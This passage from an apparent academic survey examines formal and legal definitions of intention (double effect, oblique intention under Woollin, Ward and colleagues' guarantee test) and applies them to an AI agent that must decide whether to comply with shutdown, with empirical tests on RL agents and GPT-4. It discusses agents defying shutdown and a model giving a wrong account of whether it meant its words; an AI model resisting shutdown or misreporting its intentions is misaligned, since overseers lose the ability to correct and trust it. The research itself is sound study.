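The line between causing and constituting also depends on which background facts we hold fixed. Being struck by a trolley constitutes being hurt only given what trolleys and bodies are like. If we may hold such facts fixed, we could arguably also hold fixed that nobody else will finish moving the files, and stopping would then constitute leaving them unmoved. William Fitzpatrick needs a rule about which facts to hold fixed, and the choice of rule could decide the shutdown case.

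### Involving someone in a harm

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid the problem with a version of double effect that does not depend on whether the agent intends the harm. It counts against any choice in which the agent directly intends to affect someone and harm will follow. Quinn calls this direct agency. In indirect agency, the agent either does not directly intend to affect the victims or intends an effect that does not contribute to their harm.

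This works well for the loop. The agent intends the trolley to hit the man, and the hit kills him, so his death comes about through direct agency. The answer is the same if the modeller merges the hit and the death into one variable. Terror Bomber likewise intends to involve the civilians in an explosion, even if he hopes only that they will seem dead for a short time. Quinn thought this covered even Lewis's bomber, because that pilot intends the bombs to explode over the victims.

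The test applies to shutdown only if the task's failure harms somebody. Suppose the company's customers lose access to any files left half-moved. The agent in the original model stops to avoid defying its operator and would stop even if there were no customers, so it harms them indirectly. If it has to break off the transfer of their files before it can exit, it deliberately does something to their property for its own purposes, so it seems to harm them directly. With this test, we no longer have to decide whether breaking off the transfer and losing access to the files are one outcome or two.

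To apply Quinn's test, we have to decide what counts as involving someone. The agent intends its own shutdown, and the shutdown harms the customers. The harm is indirect only if switching itself off is not something the agent does *to* the customers, and those who were relying on it might dispute that. The test also applies only when someone is harmed, and it replaces the question of whether the agent intends its task to fail.

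Fischer and colleagues argue that the problem of closeness returns in any case. In one of their examples, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he persuades Sam to drive to a coffeehouse, knowing that drunk drivers are racing nearby and that Sam will be killed. Because Jack involves Sam in something for his own purposes and Sam dies as a result, Quinn must call this direct agency. But Jack needs only Sam's absence, and his reasons are structured like Strategic Bomber's.

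Quinn could require the harm to come from the same aspect of Sam's involvement that is useful to Jack. Jack's agency would then be indirect, because Sam's absence from the library did not kill him. But the sophisticated terror bomber's agency would also be indirect, because seeming dead did not harm the civilians. To count the bomber's agency as direct and Jack's as indirect, Quinn would have to say how closely the useful aspect and the harm must be connected, which is the question he had hoped to avoid.

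The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing the surgical cases, reports that no clear resolution of the closeness problem has emerged. Modellers therefore have no agreed rule from philosophy for dividing a situation into variables.

### Logics that track the agent's question

Some logicians approach side effects by asking what an agent's decision is about. *Hyperintensional Intention* discusses a theory by Beddor and Goldstein in which every intention is an answer to the question "what to do?". The question divides the possible worlds into options. An agent intends something only if it is true in every world the agent is aiming for and its subject matter is part of the agent's question.

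Suppose the shutdown agent recognises only two possibilities, stopping with the task undone and running with the task done. The questions "Does it shut down?" and "Does the task fail?" then divide the possibilities in the same way, so an agent that intends to shut down also intends its task to fail. If we add a third possibility, in which the agent stops and another program finishes the task, the two questions can have different answers, and the agent can intend to shut down without intending the task to fail. The theory therefore gives much the same results as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule about what an agent can imagine.

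*Hyperintensional Intention* argues that even this theory attributes too many intentions. Suppose a customer asks a railway clerk for a ticket for train (2;13), which the clerk knows is the code for the train leaving platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk intends to hand over a ticket for train (2;13), but does not intend to hand over a ticket for a one o'clock departure, because the clerk is not thinking about times or platforms. The two descriptions are true in the same possible worlds, so dividing up worlds cannot explain the difference.

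In the proposed logic, a decision problem is instead a basic object with no internal structure, paired with a list of statements that would help to solve it. The list can include one statement and omit another that is true in exactly the same worlds, so the logic is hyperintensional, meaning that it distinguishes between necessarily equivalent statements. Intentions must still be consistent, and an agent that intends two things must also intend them together.

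This goes further than the causal definitions can. In another example, a dental patient who is certain to lose his teeth accepts a treatment that gives him a 50% chance of keeping them. He intends to have a 50% chance of keeping his teeth, but not a 50% chance of losing them. A causal model would have one variable for the chance, so no intervention could change the chance of keeping them without changing the chance of losing them. Under the new logic, an agent can also intend "shutdown" and not "failure" even when both names refer to the same value of the same variable, as they do for the agent keeping watch until midnight.

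It is hard to know what belongs on the list of things the agent is deciding. Under the logic's rules, a statement and its negation help to solve the same problems, so if finishing the task is part of what the agent is deciding, failing to finish it is too. An agent that then stops, and aims only for worlds where the task stays undone, intends the failure, even if it would much rather have finished.

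One of the paper's examples suggests how to resist this. A citizen pays her taxes, knowing that the monarch always spends them on ceremonies. She intends to pay but not to fund the ceremonies, because she controls the payment but not how the monarch spends it. Similarly, the shutdown agent controls whether it stops but not whether stopping leaves the job undone. If it had to abort the job first, the failure would be a step under its control and would belong on the list.

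In a causal model, this last result follows from the order of the arrows, whereas the modeller has to write it into the logic by hand. The logic can, however, distinguish agents that the causal definitions treat alike. Two agents might have identical utilities and beliefs, and both be slightly glad to see their task fail. If one was asking whether to obey and the other was asking how to get out of the work, only the second would intend the failure. But the logic doesn't determine which question an agent was asking, so an observer would have to find that out some other way.

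## Near-certain side effects that the law may count as intended

An English criminal court can often avoid deciding how finely to divide an outcome. If Foot's explorers were virtually certain that the trapped man would die, a jury may find that they intended his death, even if they aimed only to blow him to pieces. Lawyers call this oblique intention, as distinct from direct intention, which covers what a person acts in order to bring about.

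The causal definitions cover only direct intention, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge about their own. Ashton illustrates the gap with a case from *Reform of Offences against the Person* (2015), by the Law Commission of England and Wales, in which the owner of a plane bombs it for the insurance money. The owner does not want to kill the passengers, but knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes.

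### English law after Woollin

Murder in England requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury, but no statute defines intention, and the courts have changed what counts as intention several times. In *Hyam*, reported in 1975, a woman had burnt down a rival's house and killed the rival's children. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld her murder conviction, although the trial judge had told the jury that it was enough if she knew that death or serious injury was highly probable. In 1986, the Court of Appeal required virtual certainty instead.

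The House of Lords confirmed the stricter test in *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull. The prosecution accepted that he did not want to kill or seriously injure his son. The trial judge told the jury that they could find an intention to injure if Woollin had recognised a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Under the approved direction, a jury may find intention only if it is sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this.

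Judges have differed on whether a jury must find intention when a result was foreseen as virtually certain, or only may. Lord Steyn wrote in *Woollin* that, under this direction, such a result "is an intended result". But in 2003 the Court of Appeal held that a judge had been wrong to tell a jury that it *must* find intention in such a case. The Law Commission's *Homicide law* (2025) reports an objection by two legal scholars, Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth, that jurors are not told when to decline to find it. In 2006 the Commission had described this discretion as a drawback that had to be accepted to avoid complexity. A formal definition has to give an answer in every case, so it cannot allow this discretion.

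Whether the law counts near-certain side effects as intended may soon matter more. The Law Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026) proposes to reserve the mandatory life sentence for killers who intended to kill. Currently, an intention to cause serious injury is enough. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in 2028.

### Purpose and knowledge

Tadros would prefer to define intention narrowly and then list the other states of mind that are bad enough for murder. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, which many US states have adopted at least in part, offers a model for this. Under the code, people cause a result *purposely* if causing it is their "conscious object", and *knowingly* if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it.

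The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* describes a children's rights advocate who blows up a factory that relies on child labour. The advocate is practically certain that the night guard will die but would prefer that he not be hurt. The advocate kills the guard knowingly, but does so with the purpose of destroying the factory, not of killing him.

This vocabulary suits the causal definitions well. The guarantee test checks for something like purpose, and knowledge can be assessed from a probability alone, so one can report both without deciding which to call "intention".

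### The plane under both definitions

Ashton applies two definitions to the plane example, one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and an earlier one by Kleiman-Weiner and others (2015). In Ashton's model, the payout is worth 100 to the owner, and going shopping instead of planting the bomb is worth 1. Ashton specifies only that the value of the deaths is negative. If it is −10 and everything goes to plan, bombing is worth 90.

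| Results of bombing guaranteed | Utility of going shopping | At least 90? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | No |
| The passengers die | 1 − 10 = −9 | No |
| The insurer pays | 1 + 100 = 101 | Yes |
| The plane explodes | 1 + 100 − 10 = 91 | Yes |

The payout and the explosion each pass the test as a minimal set. The deaths fail the test alone, and a set that already passes would no longer be minimal if they were added, so they count as a side effect, like the death of the one person in the basic trolley case.

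The 2015 definition uses a version of the removal test. The analyst starts with the best outcome the agent foresees, weighting utility by probability. Here the plane explodes, the passengers die and the insurer pays. The analyst then works backwards through the variables that the decision can affect, forbidding each one's value in that outcome. If the agent's best policy changes, the agent intended that value. A decision counts as intended if forbidding it lowers the agent's expected utility. If the insurer could not pay, bombing would be worth −10 and the owner would go shopping, so the owner intended the payout. If the passengers could not die, bombing would be worth 100 and the owner would still plant the bomb, so the owner did not intend the deaths.

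The two definitions therefore support the owner's plea that the deaths were not the aim. Ashton does not regard this as a mistake about direct intention, but worries that almost anyone accused of a crime could make the same plea, and that software is more likely to cause harm as a side effect of pursuing another goal than to have harm as its goal.

### Ashton's extension

Ashton adds a definition of oblique intention to each account. In the version for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, the agent must already intend to bring about some outcome by its action. It obliquely intends a side effect if either of these probabilities exceeds a threshold C, which lies between 0 and 1:

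- (a) the probability of the side effect, given the action
- (b) the probability of the side effect, given the action and given that the intended outcome occurs

The side effect must also involve different variables from the intended outcome. An agent therefore cannot obliquely intend something it already intends directly, or the opposite of what it intends.

The version for the 2015 account works the same way for a single variable. Clause (a) uses the probability of the side effect under the agent's policy, and clause (b) uses its probability given a separate result the agent intends. Once an analyst has established a direct intention, neither version requires the agent's utilities. Ashton expects this to make oblique intention easier to prove.

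If the bomb is reliable, the passengers' deaths satisfy both clauses. Clause (b) covers unreliable bombs. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, planting it is worth 0.015 × 90 = 1.35, which is still better than shopping. The deaths have a probability of only 0.015, so they do not satisfy clause (a), but they are certain if the insurer pays, so they satisfy clause (b). As with direct intention, the probabilities come from the owner's beliefs, so an owner who has unknowingly bought a fake bomb from the police still obliquely intends the deaths.

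Clause (b) follows a Home Office draft bill, under which people intend a result if they know that, should they succeed in their purpose, it would occur in the ordinary course of events. The *Woollin* direction has no such clause and requires death to be a virtually certain result of what the defendant did, so, read literally, it would not cover the owner of the unreliable bomb. The Lords accepted a similar gap. They thought that a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team might be guilty only of manslaughter, because the terrorist did not foresee that death as virtually certain.

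Ashton's formal clauses also count too many outcomes as obliquely intended, because they don't require causation. Suppose the bomb works only in freezing weather, and the model has a variable for frost. Frost is certain given that the insurer pays, so by clause (b) the owner obliquely intends the frost. Anything that was going to happen regardless, such as the sun's rising, satisfies clause (a). Ashton's companion paper, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, avoids this by requiring that the action, or the action together with the intended result, cause the side effect. The formal version needs the same requirement.

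The choice of variables also affects which side effects count as obliquely intended. The legal scholar J. C. Smith argued that people should not count as obliquely intending a result they are acting to avoid. In Smith's example, a father throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause grave injuries but that the fire would kill the child. If one variable covers both injury and death, the father directly intends to affect it, so Ashton's rule about separate variables excludes the injuries from what he obliquely intends. If injury and death are separate variables, he obliquely intends the injuries.

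Systems that act many times raise a related difficulty. If an algorithm makes 1,000 decisions and each has an independent 0.5% chance of killing someone, the probability of at least one death is about 99.3%. At a threshold of 0.99, the algorithm obliquely intends that at least one person will die, but it does not obliquely intend any particular person's death.

### Twelve requirements

Ashton's companion paper lists twelve requirements for a definition of intent suited to algorithms.

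| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Agents can intend only what they are aware of, or could be. |
| Freedom | The agent must have been able to choose another action. |
| Performance | The agent must act. Nobody intends to win a lottery without buying a ticket. |
| Causal link | The action must cause the result. |
| Foresight | The agent must foresee that the action can cause the result. |
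| No minimum likelihood | A directly intended result need not be likely. |
| Means-end consistency | An agent that directly intends an end also intends the necessary means. |
| Oblique intention | An agent can obliquely intend extremely likely side effects. |
| Commitment | To intend a future result, the agent must be committed to acting for it. |
| Subjectivity | The agent's own beliefs about causes and probabilities decide the matter. |
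| Temporal consistency | The agent must have had the intention when it acted. |
| Independence from success | Whether an agent intended a result does not depend on whether it occurs. |

Ward and colleagues say that their definition satisfies several of these. They claim means-end consistency and independence from success, and they prove a causal link. They use Louis and the pedestrian to show that intention depends on what the agent believes and foresees. Their robotic surgeon intends a recovery that it considers unlikely, which satisfies the rule about likelihood. They leave out oblique intention. They also leave out commitment, because they do not try to define intentions for the future.

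Ashton's definition of direct intent is much broader than theirs. The agent must have had an alternative, must be able to observe or infer the result, and must foresee that its action can cause that result. It must also either aim at the result or have had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause it. Read literally, this last condition makes the passengers' deaths directly intended, since leaving the bomb at home would have made them less likely, and oblique intention would then cover few other cases. Ashton defends the condition by arguing that it reflects how courts work. Someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires can hardly deny meaning harm. But this supports treating the choice as evidence of an aim, and an agent's known utilities can outweigh that evidence.

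### Oblique intention and shutdown

For the agent with U = 10T − 100V, task failure is a side effect of an intended shutdown, and it has a probability of 1 given that the agent complies. Both of Ashton's clauses therefore hold at any threshold, and the agent obliquely intends its task to fail. (Under Ashton's own definition of direct intent, it would intend the failure directly, because carrying on would have prevented it.)

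The same is true of the agent that cares only about defiance, and of the agent that is glad of the failure but would have carried on without the command. The three agents value the failure at −10, 0 and 1 respectively, but the clauses don't depend on these values, so oblique intention cannot distinguish a reluctant agent from a pleased one. In Model Penal Code terms, all three fail knowingly but not purposely.

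A small doubt can change whether an agent obliquely intends a side effect. If the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that another program will finish the job, the probability of failure falls to 0.95. At a threshold of 0.99, the agent no longer obliquely intends the failure, although it has no more control over the outcome than before. In the off-switch game, when the human errs 10% of the time, the probability that the human mistakenly stops a good task if the robot waits is only 0.06, so the robot does not obliquely intend that mistake by waiting.

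The extension does not cover an agent that complies only because a rule forbids defiance. Ashton requires the side effect to accompany something the agent directly intends, and under the guarantee test this agent has no direct intention. Even if its shutdown were certain to kill someone, it would not obliquely intend the death under this definition. The *Woollin* direction has no such requirement, so the formal definition is narrower here than the law it is meant to capture.

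### When the side effect is no wrong

By Ashton's definition, the plane's owner also obliquely intends not to go shopping, which Ashton finds slightly strange but unimportant. But failing the task is the same kind of side effect, because completing it is what the agent gives up by choosing to comply. If an agent obliquely intends everything it is certain to give up by a choice, then calling the failure obliquely intended adds only that the agent knew what it was giving up.

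Courts avoid this triviality by asking about oblique intention only for results that the criminal law forbids, such as death or serious injury. Leaving a file transfer unfinished at the operator's request is not an offence, so the agent has nothing to defend. The label matters more if the agent is running a patient's ventilator and knows that stopping will kill the patient. If the agent then claimed that it only meant to obey, it would be making the same defence as the plane owner.

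Oblique intention does not settle whether the agent acted wrongly. Ashton points out that a surgeon may be certain to cause serious harm in a lifesaving operation, and that the surgeon is excused by the doctrine of double effect or the defence of necessity rather than by a lack of intention.

The distinction is useful in design. Ashton suggests that an algorithm could use definitions of intent to filter out harmful plans before acting. Suppose an engineer builds a filter that rejects any plan with a forbidden result that the agent intends, directly or obliquely. If "task failure" is a forbidden result, the filter rejects compliance with any shutdown command that would leave a task unfinished. If defiance is also forbidden, the agent has no permitted option. A filter for direct intention alone would let the agent with U = 10T − 100V comply, but it would not reject the plane owner's plan to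 bomb the plane on the basis of the deaths. The engineer therefore needs to apply the oblique test to serious harms but not to ordinary task failure.

### "Intentionally" and "intention"

Ordinary speakers are also more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is bad. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) told 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme to increase profits. Some read that the programme would also harm the environment, and others that it would help the environment. In both versions, the chairman says he doesn't care at all about this effect, and it occurs as predicted. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said he had caused it intentionally, compared with 23% of those who read about the help. In a second experiment, 42 people read about an army officer who cares only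 about capturing a hill. When his order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had intentionally put them there, compared with 30% who said he had intentionally moved them out of the line of fire when his order did that.

Later surveys asked whether it was the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment, and considerably fewer people said it was. Apparently, many people would say that he harmed it intentionally without having the intention to harm it, like the worker at the pump.

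None of the formal definitions reproduces the gap between 82% and 23%. The chairman's utility does not depend on the environment, so under the guarantee test he intends neither the harm nor the help. He is certain of the effect in both versions, so under Ashton's clauses he obliquely intends both. The two versions differ only in whether the effect is good or bad, which neither the guarantee test nor a probability threshold takes into account. Duff's snowy lawn example suggests that speakers treat the versions differently because they call an effect intentional when somebody has reason to object to it.

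A definition that aims at common sense therefore has to choose which word to match. Ward and colleagues call their relation "intentionally causes", but it is closer to what people mean by "intention". To match "intentionally", they would have to add a judgement about which effects are bad, and their definition could then give different verdicts on two agents with the same beliefs, utilities and options. If Knobe's pattern extends to software, people would be more willing to say that the shutdown agent intentionally left the files unmoved when customers lost access to them than when nobody was affected. A survey that used only the word "intentionally" would measure people's disapproval along with their view of what the agent was trying to do.

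## Testing the definitions on people, trained agents and language models

Asking what someone acted *in order to* achieve avoids some of the ambiguity of "intentionally". In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (2015), Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues asked 100 people this kind of question about trolley problems and compared the answers with the predictions of a formal definition, the one Ashton later applied to the owner who bombs a plane.

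### Why did Hank throw the switch?

As in the plane example, the definition applies a removal test to an influence diagram of the agent's decision. Throwing a switch slightly lowers the agent's utility, so an agent with nothing to gain doesn't throw it. This prevents the ties that cause problems for Definition 4.4. The two definitions agree in the basic trolley case and the loop case, provided that hitting the man and killing him are separate variables.

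Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues added a layout that requires a plan. One person is on the main track, five are on the side track, and nobody is on a further branch that a second switch opens. Throwing only the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, but throwing both saves everyone. The definition applies to the whole plan, so it implies that an agent who throws both intends to save all six.

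Onlookers see only what the agent does, so in the model they must also infer what the agent wants. In the version that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report, the onlooker first assumes a 10% chance that the agent wants as many deaths as possible. Otherwise, there is a 5% chance for each track that the agent wants the people on it dead. If we leave out the model's random noise, only 5% of the agents who would throw the switch when it saves five people and kills one want that person dead, while all of those who would throw it when it saves one and kills five want the five dead.

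The participants read 11 versions of the basic case, in which a man called Hank throws the switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank threw it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he threw it in order not to kill those on the main track. In every version, they were more likely to say that he acted to save people than to kill them. They were most likely to say that he acted to kill when throwing the switch saved no lives on balance and when it sent the trolley towards his brother.

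The correlation between the model's predictions and the average answers was 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and 0.95 with three. To predict what people would find permissible, the model gave a weight of 0.8 to whether Hank seemed to intend harm and 0.2 to the net number of lives saved.

This is good evidence that people infer intentions from choices much as a rational onlooker would. It is weaker evidence for the definition itself, because the 11 versions differed only in who was on the tracks. The participants did not judge the loop or the layout with two switches. In the basic layout, each death and each rescue contributes separately to utility, so the removal test and the guarantee test give the same result. Telling the two tests apart would require a case with a backup, such as the person who asks two friends for a lift.

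### A rival definition of "intentionally"

Other psychologists have tried to explain the word "intentionally", which Knobe's participants used unevenly. In *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, Quillien and German (2021) propose that people think an agent did something intentionally if the agent's attitude towards it caused it to happen, in the usual way, through a decision. An attitude is how much the agent values an outcome, and it can be positive, neutral or negative. Under this proposal, we change the agent's values and see whether the outcome would have been different, whereas in the guarantee test we hold the values fixed and change the outcome.

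In the first study, 195 people read 19 short sentences about a woman called Anne, such as "Anne was sweating" and "Anne watered her new plants". Half rated how intentional each event was, and the others rated how far it depended on whether Anne wanted it to happen. Across the 19 sentences, the two average ratings had a correlation of 0.96.

Later studies used more unusual cases. The table shows average ratings on scales of 1 to 7, except for the chairman case, which used a scale of 1 to 9.

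| Story | Intentional | Caused by the agent's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, who wants to kill Bob, sees him in the road and runs him over | 6.78 | 6.17 |
| Alice, driving to buy a gun to kill Bob, runs him over without recognising him | 2.76 | 3.48 |
| An agent succeeds at something it thought almost impossible | 4.64 | 4.88 |
| A chairman who doesn't care about the environment harms it | 7.26 | 7.23 |
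| A chairman who doesn't care about the environment helps it | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Office workers cool a room by sending a request through a brain implant | 5.26 | 5.22 |
| A brain implant detects that office workers want a cooler room | 3.15 | 4.64 |

The second story is nearly the same as the one about Louis and the pedestrian, and most people agreed with Ward and colleagues' verdict. The third row combines three stories, including one about a worker who presses a reactor's shutdown button without the key card he believes he needs. People gave the agents in these stories middling to high ratings for intention, even though they rated the agents' confidence at only 2.24. This somewhat supports Ashton's rule that an intended result need not be likely.

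Quillien and German explain the chairman's case by the alternative people imagine, a chairman who cares about the environment as much as he should. That chairman would have cancelled the harmful programme but still approved the helpful one, so only the harm depended on the real chairman's attitude.

A correlation between causal judgements and judgements of intention does not show which produces the other. The best evidence that causal judgements come first is a study in which about 130 people read about a two-member committee voting on a funding request. One member nearly always votes yes and the other nearly always votes no, but this time both vote yes. When approval required both votes, participants rated the member who usually votes no as acting more intentionally than the other member (5.67 against 5.22). When one vote was enough, they rated him as acting less intentionally (4.83 against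 5.39). Models of causal judgement had predicted this reversal, which a general tendency to blame people for unusual behaviour would not produce.

Quillien's newer paper, *Luck and intentional action*, applies the theory to lucky successes. In one study, 198 people read about expert and clumsy marksmen who hit their targets. The average intentionality rating was 6.65 for experts and 5.19 for clumsy shooters. Judgements about whether the agent's desire caused the hit predicted these ratings better than judgements about whether the agent knew how to hit the target or had made a hit more likely.

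Quillien also discusses a puzzle that bears on means-end consistency. Joan pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random, hoping to open box eight, which contains poison that will kill Bill. Box eight opens and Bill dies. People tend to say that she killed Bill intentionally but did not open box eight intentionally. Under Definition 6, however, she does intentionally cause it to open. Suppose Bill's death is worth 10 to Joan and pulling the lever lowers her utility by 0.5. Pulling then has an expected utility of 0.5, since box eight has a one-in-ten chance of opening. If box eight were sure to open whenever the lever would have opened it, not pulling would have a higher expected utility of 1, so the definition is met.

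The proposal would also count some unwanted task failures as intentional. The shutdown agent with U = 10T − 100V would have carried on if it had valued its task at more than 100, so the failure depends on how little it values the task. People may call the failure intentional if they think the agent should have cared more, as they might if the agent were running a ventilator. Under the guarantee test, the failure is a side effect regardless of what people think the agent should have valued.

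### Observing whether behaviour changes

Applying the guarantee test directly requires the agent's utilities and its model of the world, which are hard to obtain for a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, Definition 13, which represents a system as a rule that gives a policy for each way of altering the environment. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if the outcome belongs to a set of outcomes whose guarantee changes the policy, and guaranteeing only part of that set does not. For example, if Mr Jones stops watering once somebody guarantees green grass on dry days, he had been watering to keep the grass green.

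Theorem 14 states that this version matches Definition 6 under two conditions:

- The system is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it maximises expected utility under every intervention.
- It chooses its original policy over an alternative only if the original is strictly better, so it switches when there is a tie.

The second condition is necessary because a tie counts as passing the guarantee test. Under Definition 6, for instance, the agent with U = −10T intends its task to fail, although guaranteeing the failure only makes it indifferent. If it still kept stopping, its behaviour would not change, and Definition 13 would not detect the intention.

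With more than two options, the match also depends on how we read the third clause of Definition 6. Take the man who chose the job that would impress his girlfriend over the one that would please his parents. If her admiration were guaranteed, he would switch to the other job. Since that guarantee is enough to change his behaviour, no larger set containing it is minimal, and Definition 13 implies that he did not intend to earn the money. If we test smaller sets against one alternative at a time, Definition 6 implies that he did, because he would stay at home only if both the money and her admiration were guaranteed. The theorem therefore holds only on the stricter reading, where smaller sets must fail against every alternative. An experimenter could still detect the intention to earn money by withdrawing the second job. The problem does not arise for an agent whose only options are to comply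 or carry on.

### Agents that play a video game

Ward and colleagues first apply Definition 13 to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game. The player starts at the left of each level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The coin is normally at the far right, so an agent can succeed in training by learning either to get the coin or to reach the end of the level.

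One agent was trained only on such levels. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, which practically guaranteed that it would get the coin, it still headed for the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was right in front of it, so getting the coin had been its reason for going to the end.

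The first conclusion is slightly too strong. An agent that valued both the coin and the end of the level would also have kept going, just as Louis would still plant his bomb if only one of his two victims were sure to die anyway. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every minimal set is infeasible, and that the result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. But the first agent also ignored coins in other parts of the level, which suggests it did not value them at all.

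### The intention quotient

A different approach compares an agent's behaviour with the most and least effective ways of causing an event. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, designed it for investigating accidents. Let P be the probability that the agent's policy leads to the event, and let Pmax and Pmin be the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy would give. They define two quantities:

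- scope of agency = Pmax − Pmin
- intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

For example, suppose a car's policy gives a 65% chance of hitting a pedestrian, while other policies could raise the chance to 80% or lower it to 20%. The scope of agency is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the intention quotient is (0.65 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.75. In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. They also require a scope of agency of at least 0.5, because behaviour is weak evidence of an agent's aims when the agent has little influence over the event.

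The case study simulates a car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck has blocked its view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, so the accident alone did not provide enough evidence for a verdict. The method then generated similar scenarios by varying the ice, the pedestrian's caution and the truck, and averaged the results. With these scenarios included, one driving policy scored 0.86 and another 0.14, which was enough for a verdict on each. A third scored 0.53, and even 100 scenarios were not enough for a verdict on it. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, also uses the quotient to help determine responsibility when an autonomous system causes unintended harm.

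But the quotient does not distinguish aims from side effects. In the shutdown model, the task fails if and only if the agent complies, so the quotient for task failure is 1 for every agent that complies, including one that regrets the failure. Similarly, a car that drove fast only to save time might score highly for hitting pedestrians. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say their method provides only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because it does not consider what the agent believes.

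Extra scenarios would help if they separated the outcomes. For example, one could again offer the agent a second program to finish the job, where starting it would reduce the agent's utility by 1. The agent with U = 10T − 100V would start the program, so its quotient for task failure would be 0 in this scenario and 0.5 on average across the two. The agent with U = −10T would not start it, so its quotient would be 1 in both.

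### Learners without a model

Definition 13 requires an agent that can respond to a guarantee, but a model-free learner only looks up an action for the state it observes. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* argues that we can still attribute intentions to such an agent if we consider it together with its training environment. On one of Duff's accounts, people intend a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This account does not require planning. The agent's reward can stand in for wanting, and its training made an action more likely because the action tended to produce the result.

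The paper concedes that this may stretch the idea of belief too far, since the agent cannot predict what its actions will do. It also suggests a test based on disappointment for agents with a value function, which estimates the reward still to come. Presumably, that estimate would fall if an intended outcome didn't occur. But it would also fall if a welcome side effect didn't occur, so the test would need something more to distinguish the two.

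If the training environment matters this much, an experimenter should guarantee the outcome during training as well as afterwards. Suppose an agent has learned to stop whenever a red light comes on. It may keep stopping even when its task is bound to fail, because it has always done so. Retraining it in an environment where the task always fails would show whether stopping had been worthwhile because it prevented completion. If so, and if stopping slightly reduces its reward, the retrained agent will learn to carry on, but if it had been stopping to avoid a penalty for defiance, it will still learn to stop.

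### Guarantees in words

Experimenters can give a language model a guarantee by adding a sentence to its prompt. Ward and colleagues tried this with GPT-4. They argued that GPT-4 is roughly robustly optimal because it adapts to a wide range of tasks, and they counted a change in the meaning of its answer as a change of policy.

In one demonstration, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, unless the user was allergic. By Definition 13, this change is evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to make the user seek help.

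In another test, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It dropped the hints if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. In a further version, the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey", which its written reasoning described as a necessary step. It moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey", so it had treated "monkey" as a means to that end.

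These are early illustrations using single prompts and a model from 2023. The apple serves as a control, showing that GPT-4 did not leave out its hints just because the user mentioned a fruit, but the ambulance demonstration has no such control.

A deeper problem is that a sentence in a prompt provides information, as seeing the sprinkler run does, whereas an intervention does not. The added sentence can therefore change the model's beliefs about many things besides the outcome the sentence is supposed to guarantee. The news about the ambulance, for example, might suggest that a dispatcher has already assessed the patient.

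The translation of the explosives instructions shows how misleading this can be. GPT-4 translated the text at first, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make the explosive. Taken literally, Definition 13 implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to give the user this knowledge. Ward and colleagues consider two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, in which case it had not intended to teach the user anything dangerous. Or it may have understood the text all along, but given more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful once the user named the explosive. The user's claim would then have changed GPT-4's goals, and teaching the user may have been intentional.

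One could test this by naming the explosive without saying that the user already knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the guarantee would not explain the change. That result would remove the reason for thinking that GPT-4 had wanted to inform the user, though it would not show whether the name had changed its beliefs or its goals.

In an experiment described in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence. A neutral sentence that named no action changed the agent's preferred action 9.6% of the time. This suggests that experimenters testing intention should compare each guarantee with a neutral sentence of similar form, although this experiment did not guarantee any outcome and so did not test intention itself.

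The model's own account of what it intended may be unreliable, though asking for it would be simpler. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a word into a Claude model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models typically said it was an accident. But when the researchers also inserted the corresponding concept into the model's earlier internal activity, the model said it had meant the word. This second answer was wrong about where the word came from, since the researchers had supplied it in both cases.

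### A test for accepted shutdown

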